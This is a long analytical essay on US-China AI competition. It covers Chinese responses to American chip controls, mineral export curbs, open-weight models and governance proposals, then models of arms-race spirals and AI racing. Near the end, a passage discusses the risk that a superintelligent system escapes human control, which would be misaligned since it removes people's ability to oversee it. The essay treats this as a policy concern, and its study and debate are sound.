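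Chinese officers closely followed the Third Offset strategy. Their armed forces had been slow to adopt computers and networks, and Kania (2017) found in *Battlefield Singularity* that officers feared another "generational gap" with the American military. Chinese military writers also adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop," who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop," who only supervises. The distinction also appears in a patent for controlling several drones at once. According to Ding, the armed forces responded to the Third Offset by revising their modernisation plans to invest more in AI.

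AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 reached a much wider audience. The next month, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, attended a workshop on what the match meant for command in war. When AlphaGo later played Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one, the government banned news outlets from covering the match. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania wrote that worry about "Western" AI had "catalyzed to some extent" the state's support for the technology. "Western" is more accurate than "American" because DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, is a London laboratory with an American owner, and AlphaGo was not an act of American policy.

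The Obama administration's three reports on AI, the first published in October 2016, drew attention in China. Searches for AI jumped on Baidu, the country's main search engine, though the biggest jump of the year had followed AlphaGo's win. Ding noted that some analysts saw similarities between these reports and the State Council's plan, which suggests that the plan's drafters had read the reports. He also translated a chapter by researchers from the technology company Tencent and a state think tank, who labelled the American strategy "defend the lead." They wrote that America's every move in AI "necessarily affects the fate of all of humanity," and they wanted China to go from catching up with others to leading.

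Chinese interest in AI predates both AlphaGo and the Obama reports. The state had funded early AI research since the 1980s. By 2015, Baidu's head was lobbying for a "China Brain" project, and the government had included robotics and smart manufacturing in its Made in China 2025 programme. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* therefore goes too far when it treats AlphaGo and the reports as the two moments that set off China's AI plans.

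AI did become a higher priority during 2016, though. In July, officials published a list of 15 scientific megaprojects, which bring substantial funding, and AI was not on it. They added it in February 2017. AlphaGo had won four months before the list came out, while the Obama reports appeared between the list and the addition, so the timing slightly favours the reports as the cause, although officials may have drafted the list before the match. Ding also warned that Americans may be assuming Chinese officials react to events as Americans would. Most likely, these events sped up and shaped a plan that China would have written in some form anyway.

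### Why Beijing sees containment

In April 2015 the Obama administration restricted chip sales to Chinese supercomputing centres. Three years later the Trump administration cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken American sanctions, and nearly bankrupted it. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a leader of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told senior legislators that China needed core technologies under its own control to "avoid repeating this disaster." Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, had made a similar point that April, saying that Americans controlled the market for chips and might suddenly stop selling.

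The controls of October 2022 confirmed a fear Chinese leaders already had. The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December Beijing filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. In March 2023 Xi said Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China.

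Biden's officials rejected this. Jake Sullivan said in April 2023 that the controls were tailored to national security and were not a "technology blockade." But in September 2022 he had called for the largest possible lead in advanced chips, so a Chinese official would have had trouble working out what would satisfy him.

The two governments also see AI differently. Transformer cites an article in the state newspaper People's Daily in which China's planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Someone who thinks of AI that way sees chip controls as an attempt to hold back the whole economy, but an American who sees AI mainly as a weapon, or as a route to AGI, can sincerely call the same controls narrow.

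By 2026 Chinese officials were also accusing Washington of protecting a monopoly. In April the Foreign Ministry called American claims about stolen AI technology "utterly groundless," according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In September three American security agencies jointly warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The Commerce Ministry replied that the warning showed America's pursuit of "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly," as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported.

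China's Ministry of Commerce had made its fullest case in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the spokesperson called the threats "a classic case of hegemonic behavior" and said there was no evidence for the accusations. The spokesperson cited how soon Chinese models had followed American ones as proof of Chinese ability, but this is weak proof because a laboratory can start collecting answers from a rival's model the day it goes on sale. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none.

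State media have offered a simpler motive. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) cites an American analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. A company with such high prices has an obvious reason to want cheaper rivals kept out. American critics of the industry make the same argument, and it has the same limit when Chinese state media make it.

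Chinese officials have also begun to fear American models themselves. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that these officials saw Anthropic's Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and asked why the company denied China access to it for normal purposes. They were considering a list of countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. This fear is better founded than the talk of monopoly, because Anthropic's leaders had reportedly described their new system in similar terms that March.

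### Chinese dissent

Some Chinese scholars have questioned parts of the official line. In January 2022 an institute at Peking University published a study of technological decoupling that concluded both countries would lose but China would probably lose more. The study, which disappeared from the internet within days, didn't deny that Washington wanted to hold China back, but it argued that China was less able to bear this than official confidence implied.

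Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Official statements at the time, by contrast, stressed that the controls would fail and would hurt American companies.

A more recent disagreement concerns safety. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry dismissed warnings about China from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "fearmongering." Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the same month that it would be a mistake "to dismiss the entire safety debate as geopolitical competition," according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). He pointed out that China was also paying more attention to the risk of losing control of AI. Sun's remark is mild, but what happened to the Peking University study suggests that scholars who disagree more strongly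 may not publish.

### Self-reliance in chips

China began trying to make its own chips long before the American controls on AI chips. The government made chip manufacturing a megaproject in 2006. In 2014, a year before the Obama administration restricted sales to the supercomputing centres, it set up a national chip fund, which eventually invested 138.7 billion yuan (about $20 billion). In 2015 it set a target of meeting 80% of domestic chip demand with Chinese production by 2030. AI chips became a separate goal in October 2017, when the science ministry announced a project to beat Nvidia's M40 chip by 20 times in performance and energy efficiency.

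Xi has called for self-reliance in AI for years. At a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, he said that China must have core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands." The Politburo next held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, and the official headline, given in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), again began with self-reliance. Xi called for work on advanced chips and core software to build "an autonomous AI system" and acknowledged that China still had "gaps," according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi says China must 'overcome' AI chip challenges* (2025).

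The timing made the second session look like a reply to Washington. China had just raised its tariffs on American goods to 125%, and ten days before the session Nvidia had disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, called the session more bad news for Nvidia in China.

Beijing's next moves are harder to explain as a response to American restrictions on chips, because Washington was now allowing some sales. In July 2025 Trump's officials agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be secretly tracked or shut down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they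 told the largest companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China.

Trump told reporters in May 2026 that China had also not bought the H200, because it "chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news.

American action seems to have affected how fast China's chip industry developed and who bought its chips more than it affected Beijing's goal. Chinese chip makers were already gaining before 2022. According to industry figures that Allen cited, their share of the home market rose from 29% in 2014 to 49% by the end of 2019, mostly in less advanced products. But he also found that China had no major maker of the processors used to train AI. In that market, Chinese companies made their big gains only after export controls forced buyers such as Alibaba to look for alternatives. Brookings scholar Kyle Chan said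 on the institution's June 2026 podcast that the controls were slowing Chinese laboratories but had given policymakers a strong reason to build a domestic supply chain.

### Rare earths and other minerals

China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, two other metals used in chips. In July 2023 the Commerce Ministry announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. It has since answered several American measures within days:

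| American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2024: new controls on chipmaking tools and on the fast memory used in AI chips | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: sweeping new tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |
| 29 September 2025: export restrictions on listed companies extended to any business they at least half own | 9 October 2025: licences for more rare earths, and for many foreign products that contain Chinese ones |

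China's October 2025 rare earth rules were its closest match to the American chip controls. Beijing claimed the power to require licenses for goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, much as Washington does for goods made with American technology. It also said it would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

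Here the timing looks like a direct response to American policy. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year and Washington suspended its September rule for the same period. But AI was only part of the quarrel, since Beijing imposed the April licences in response to tariffs. Beijing had also used rare earths as leverage long before it had any dispute with Washington over AI, when it held them back from Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010.

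### Keeping people and companies at home

At the end of February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might give away confidential information. They also feared that the United States might have an executive detained and use the case as a bargaining chip. They had in mind Canada's arrest of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in December 2018.

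Meng's arrest makes it plausible that American conduct prompted this advice, but China had its own reason to guard its experts, because they were scarce. A Tsinghua University study counted 977 top AI researchers in China at the end of 2017, compared with 5,518 in the United States. The report also came five weeks after DeepSeek released R1, by which time the company's engineers had become far more valuable to rivals.

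In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were also consulting companies on ways to stop the West acquiring advanced Chinese technology and star start-ups, according to a list of news stories kept by the Hoover Institution (2026). In 2017 Washington had been worried about Chinese investment in American AI start-ups and was debating whether to screen more of the deals.

### Open-weight models

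Chinese companies had their own reasons to release their models for free, apart from any state strategy to defeat the American technology stack. A company short of chips cannot serve millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but it can let them run its model on their own hardware. Free release also wins users and attracts engineers. Meta had already shown with its Llama models in 2023 that a company behind the leaders could gain influence this way.

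The chip controls probably strengthened the first of these reasons. They can't account for the whole strategy, since Meta also released open models and had all the chips it could buy. Not all Chinese companies have followed the strategy either. Alibaba, for example, has kept Qwen3-Max closed.

American policy has contributed more to demand for these models than to their development. On the Brookings podcast of 23 June 2026, David Edelman said he had heard from Europeans at the Munich Security Conference who were very anxious about depending on American AI companies, whose services Washington might one day cut off. Eleven days earlier, the Commerce Department had done something close to that when it made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published within three days of the order,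 called it a "new policy turn." A company that has downloaded Kimi's weights does not risk being cut off in this way.

Chinese officials also use the free models to argue against American restrictions. In its July 2026 statement, the Commerce Ministry said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. As American companies depend more on these models, more of them will object when Washington proposes to punish the laboratories that make them.

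### China's proposals for governing AI

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China issued a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan there, on subjects such as safety, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries. Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

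Chinese leaders had settled on Li's main ideas earlier, though many observers took them as an answer to Trump and the contrast certainly helped Li. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called AI an international public good, promised to help poorer countries and wanted a global framework of rules "as soon as possible," according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

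An earlier proposal by Xi, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, had more to do with American policy. In it, China objected to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to the chip controls. China's proposals for AI rules are therefore partly a campaign against those controls. A country that signed up to Xi's principles would find it harder to join an American embargo.

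Chinese concern about AI's dangers predates the campaign. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior legislator and former diplomat, told a conference in Beijing that countries should cooperate "to preemptively prevent the threat of AI." Allen heard similar worries in private from diplomats and military scholars, one of whom feared that states would attack more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. He noted as a reason for doubt that in April 2018 China had backed a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have stopped almost nothing. Allen did not conclude that the officials were lying, since governments have often regretted an arms race while taking part in it.

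### How American language lands

Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai for the 2025 conference when the American plan came out. Trump's officials wrote in its first sentence that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A Chinese official who proposes delaying a model for testing has to explain why China should slow down when its rival has said it intends to win.

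This is one person's remark at one meeting, and China kept working on AI safety policy afterwards. In April Xi had called for new AI laws and better monitoring of risks. Regulators issued a revised safety framework that September, and in October legislators added AI to the national cybersecurity law. Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell whether those rules would have been stricter if Washington had used different language.

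There is better evidence that a careless phrase affected trade. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that senior Chinese leaders felt insulted by Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that this helped prompt the official guidance against buying the H20. Lutnick was explaining to Americans why the sale was safe, but by describing dependence as its purpose, he gave Beijing a good reason to refuse.

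Harsh language from one side also gives the other something to demand. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster said that before any serious talks on AI, Washington must prove that its own companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The demand would have been awkward to answer, since most American safety commitments that year were voluntary.

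### Whether Beijing would have acted the same way anyway

China hawks in Washington think American restraint would have changed very little. They argue that if Beijing has meant to replace American chips since at least 2014, every chip sold to China only helps it through the years when it still needs them. Chhabra (2025), who worked on the 2022 controls before he joined Anthropic, told senators that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough." He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

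The hawks' view of Beijing's aims is well supported. The chip fund, the 80% target and the push for AI all came before the 2022 controls, and Beijing turned down American chips when Trump offered them.

The hawks' argument is weaker on timing. The Chinese government could have pressed companies to give up Nvidia's chips at any point after 2014, but it did so in earnest only in 2025, after Washington had repeatedly shown that it would cut off the supply. Hawks can answer that Huawei had no chips good enough to replace Nvidia's before then, and both explanations may be true. The mineral controls are harder for them to explain. A government that would have acted the same way whatever Washington did had no reason to ban gallium sales the day after an American announcement, or to suspend its rare earth rules when Washington suspended a rule of its own.

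## How mutual suspicion can feed a race

In December 2024, China banned gallium sales to the United States a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China. An American official could take the ban as proof of Chinese hostility and propose more controls, which Chinese officials could in turn see as hostile. Scholars have argued since the early Cold War about whether such exchanges start with one side's ambition or with fear on both sides, and the two explanations call for opposite policies.

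### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In a security dilemma, a state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten others, because they can see its weapons but not its motives. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that "nobody wanted Japan to be insecure," which may have been true but did not change what the fleet could do. Data centres pose a similar problem, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or a search for weaknesses in another country's networks.

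MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares two ways, described by Jervis, in which states misjudge each other and end up at war. In the spiral model, one state mistakenly punishes another with threats, expecting it to behave better, but the threats frighten or anger the other into behaving worse. The first state decides that it was too mild and threatens again, until two states with only minor differences are close to war. A government that believes this model should conciliate.

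In the deterrence model, the mistake is appeasement. One state makes concessions to keep the peace, and the other concludes that threats work. The second state then demands more, ignores later warnings because the appeaser has always given way, and goes too far. If a government accepts this model, it should stand firm.

The spiral and deterrence models can both fit the same event. In October 2025, Beijing announced sweeping licensing rules for rare earths, and within weeks Beijing and Washington had each suspended a rule that the other disliked. People who believe in spirals can see this as two frightened governments calming down once each gave something up, while people who believe in deterrence can see it as Washington teaching Beijing that mineral controls get results.

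The handout lists conditions that favour firmness or conciliation. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state takes any concession as weakness. Conciliation is safer when the other state believes its demands are legitimate, even if they are not. Concessions are riskier when they add to the other side's power to take more later. These conditions conflict in the case of American chip policy. Beijing sincerely regards access to chips as a legitimate economic need, which favours selling them, but the sales would also add to what China's armed forces and laboratories can do next year, which is a reason to refuse.

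Two governments could understand each other well and still race, so better understanding would not end every spiral. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates spirals caused by misperception from those in which a state knowingly frightens others because it sees no other way to be safe. Charles Glaser made a related point in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calling the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model.

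### A game between two states

A simple game illustrates how mutual suspicion can feed a race. Two states must each decide whether to race for the most powerful AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the state that is choosing.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Jervis took this order of preferences from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. In the AI version, neither state wants to dominate, and each would rather both hold back than race alone and win.

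Let *p* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 1/2. If each state thinks the other is slightly more likely to race than not, both race, and each then has evidence that its fear was justified.

The zero in the table is the value of holding back while the rival races. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that losing the race would be a catastrophe, would put it much lower. If it is −4, restraint is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4, and beats racing only if *p* is above 5/6. A state that was 80% sure its rival would hold back would then race, though it would have held back when the value was zero. Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore produce a race between two states that would both prefer to avoid one.

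Americans had this disagreement around 1950 over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounted that opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two sides could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme, because they differed on how bad it would be if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

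People can also overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared three possibilities for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: only Britain would build one, only Russia would, or both would. Its author concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the author had never considered the possibility that neither country would. People who claim that China will build superintelligence whatever America does also leave out the possibility that neither country will build it, and they need evidence about China to justify leaving it out.

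The game also depends on each state preferring mutual restraint to winning the race. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. It would get 4 rather than 3 if the rival held back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When two states play it only once, reassurance will not make them hold back.

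### How seeing a race raises suspicion

A government can't directly observe whether its rival is afraid or ambitious, so it has to infer this from what the rival does. The inference can go wrong because frightened states race too, which makes racing weak evidence of ambition. Suppose that 30% of rivals seek dominance and always race, while the other 70% are only afraid and race 80% of the time. Out of 100 rivals, 30 race because they want dominance and 56 race because they are afraid. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a government that sees its rival race should put the chance that the rival seeks dominance at 30/86, or about 35%, up from 30%.

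Now suppose the government wrongly assumes that a fearful state would race only 10% of the time. By its reckoning, only seven fearful rivals race, so the chance that it faces a dominance-seeker is 30/37, or 81%. If the rival decides separately to race a second time, the gap between the two readings widens:

| What the observer assumes | Suspicion at first | After one race | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
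| Fearful states race 80% of the time | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Fearful states race 10% of the time | 30% | 81% | 98% |

Governments easily assume the lower figure. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any country that was not planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said no, and added that a country which felt threatened should remember the biblical line "the guilty flee when no man pursueth." A Soviet Union that was merely frightened would also have objected to NATO, but by Acheson's reasoning any objection was an admission of aggressive plans. Jervis called this a failure of empathy. Officials know that their own weapons are defensive, assume the other side knows it too, and conclude that only an aggressor would respond by arming.

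Americans who think the chip controls are obviously narrow can make this mistake about Beijing. Chinese officials can make it about Washington if they think a country worried only about its security would never have imposed them.

The two observers would also play the first game differently. The one who thinks fearful states seldom race initially puts the chance of restraint at 63%, so it holds back. When the rival races anyway, that estimate falls to 17%, and the observer starts racing against a state it now considers an aggressor. The better-informed observer puts the chance of restraint at only 14% and races from the beginning, despite understanding the security dilemma. But it still thinks its rival is probably afraid, so it has a reason to look for ways to reassure that rival.

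An observer can overcorrect by assuming that fearful states always race. It then learns nothing about a rival's intentions from seeing the rival arm, so its suspicion stays at 30% however many times this happens. It would need evidence other than weapons programmes to detect an aggressor.

People also tend to see what they expect. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some with the suit colours reversed. People took longer to recognise the altered cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. But Jervis warned against dismissing such behaviour as irrational, because evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous and nobody can rethink everything with each new fact. Even Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, interpreted each Nazi action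 to fit what he already believed, as the appeasers did.

Jervis concluded that people who feared a spiral with Moscow and people who wanted to deter Moscow disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union wanted. In the example above, they would disagree about the starting figure of 30%. If an observer starts at 5% instead and understands how often fearful states race, seeing a state race raises their suspicion to only about 6%. Americans who disagree about what China is trying to do with AI can therefore each see the same new Chinese data centre as confirming their own view.

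### When better information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) showed that better intelligence about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even if ignorance feeds suspicion.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

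Suppose two teams are complete enemies, and each team's skill could be anything from 0 to 1. If neither knows its own skill or the other's, each has to guess how much a shortcut would help. The best choice for both is a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. If both teams know both skill levels, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it were any more careful, the follower could win by cutting its own precautions. The average lead between two such teams is 1/3, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. *Racing to the precipice* describes this effect of information as surprising.

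With full information, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 between complete enemies allows a safety level of 0.2, but if the enmity is half as strong, the same lead allows 0.4. Anthropic wants chip controls to widen the American lead so that companies have time to test their models, and the formula supports that reasoning. But controls that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the safety level unchanged.

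Extra teams also make the race more dangerous. If five complete enemies know nothing about anyone's skill, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for two. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would still be five competitors if China had no AI industry, though presumably not complete enemies.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached a more hopeful result about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. The first effect is usually larger, so the race is less risky when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance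 makes victory much more likely. In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, the slightest lead decides the race, which helps explain why they found that information made it more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing earlier research, noted that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. They gave the race for the first atomic bomb as an example. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work went on, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left.

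A trailing country does not always take the risks that the leader fears. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. This finding does not extend to bitter rivals when the laggard is capable, which may be the case for the United States and China. Hatz highlights another of their results, that investing in safety can increase the danger, because a state that has made its technology somewhat safer may use it earlier, while it is still immature.

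A leader may be able to persuade a laggard not to race by offering it something in return. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei both proposed offering China something similar. When the prize for coming first is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little to gain from sharing. Nobody knows whether the present American lead is within that range, or has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing as a number from 0 to 1. These models can show which conditions matter, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

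### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's progress before. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik on a version of the same rocket. American intelligence agencies had few ways to count Soviet missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged their fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap," and John F. Kennedy repeated the warning in his 1960 presidential campaign.

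| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| The columnist Joseph Alsop, writing in 1958 about 1961 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence, August 1958, about 1961 or 1962 | perhaps 500 |
| US intelligence, September 1961, about that month | 10 to 25 |
| Launchers actually in service in 1961 | about 4 |

The missile gap was in America's favour. By the end of 1961, the United States had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines.

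In 1958 the intelligence agencies based their figure of 500 ICBMs on what Soviet industry was able to build, and they may have been right about that. But Khrushchev chose to deploy only a handful of his first ICBM, a huge rocket that took hours to prepare for launch, and to wait for better ones, so the figure was more than 100 times too high. Today's China hawks recommend the same method when they say that a careful government should plan for what China could do rather than what it seems to want.

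By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had largely shown that the feared Soviet lead in missiles did not exist, but Kennedy had already expanded the American missile programme and kept it going. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles and more than 650 missiles on submarines. In 1962, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range weapons. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States, so the warnings of 1958 were closer to the truth than when Washington had acted on them. The American build-up was not the only cause, because Soviet generals also wanted more missiles for reasons of their own.

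Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish, so Americans are unlikely to misjudge those as badly as they misjudged Soviet missiles in 1958. The missile gap ended when Americans could see the launch pads, but there may be no equivalent evidence for a secret AI programme, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the model inside it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that two governments could enter a crisis each believing it was the stronger.

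### Whether a lead lasts

Falling behind does less harm if the loser can catch up. Arbel and Tokson argue that in AI it usually can, because the leader's discoveries spread to rivals. They cite OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek matched in four months, and older cases. In one, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Knowledge also flows from China to America. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

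Arbel and Tokson think a leader that speeds up may help its rivals. Once OpenAI had shown with o1 that long reasoning worked, the contest moved from buying the most chips, where American companies were strongest, to finding better algorithms, where Chinese engineers could compete. Espionage would help rivals copy the leader's work faster, because private companies guard their models less well than governments guard nuclear secrets.

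Arbel and Tokson acknowledge two technological leads that have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Those leads depend on expensive factories and on skills people learn on the job, which a rival can't pick up from a paper or a model's answers. These examples suggest that the United States and its allies could keep an advantage in chipmaking machines long after AI models became easy to copy.

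A lead in models might last if AI starts to improve itself, and there is now evidence that AI is at least speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

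Doubling the pace of progress matters a great deal if only the leader does it. Suppose an American company starts three months ahead and doubles its pace while its Chinese rival does not. After a year, the rival is behind by 15 months of its own work. But if the rival can copy each advance within three months, it stays three months behind on the calendar while the gap in ability grows, because those three months now contain six months of progress at the old rate.

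METR's finding doesn't settle which of these will happen. It covers one company and tasks with clear goals, and most research is less clearly defined. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate, but the redactions show that Anthropic takes knowledge leaks seriously and thinks it can limit them.

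An explosion would also require each improvement to arrive sooner than the last, which a single doubling of speed does not achieve. Suppose a model's ability doubles in 12 months, then in six, then in three, and so on. After 21 months, the leader is eight times as capable as when it started, and a follower three months behind is four times as capable. Two and a half months later, they are about 48 and seven times as capable. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader's advantage in ability has grown from twofold to sevenfold.

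In this example, the follower will reach the same point three months later unless something stops it. Arbel and Tokson argue that the leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. So even if AI does improve itself explosively, a lead of a few months is decisive only if the leading government is prepared to do one of those things before its rival catches up. The trailing government can't know in advance whether the leader would, which is why the prospect of an explosion frightens even people who doubt it will happen.

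### Whether racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use that fear to argue against racing. They accept the assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first, then ask what would follow.

China would follow the same reasoning as the United States. If it believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have cause to sabotage or even bomb the data centres before the project finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways Washington might avoid this, each with a problem. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to race either. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China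 might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Spying makes matters worse for the leader, because China could erase the lead by stealing the results and would be more tempted to use force if it couldn't steal them.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if people lost control of it. The sudden jump in ability needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if people kept control, they argue, the few in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans, and could use it to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

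These dangers lower the value of a mutual race in the game. If falling behind alone is worth −4 and both racing is worth 1, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above 5/6. If a mutual race is nearly as bad as falling behind alone, say −3, that chance only has to be above 1/2. The more someone believes Katzke and Futerman about the dangers of racing, the less trust in the rival they need before holding back.

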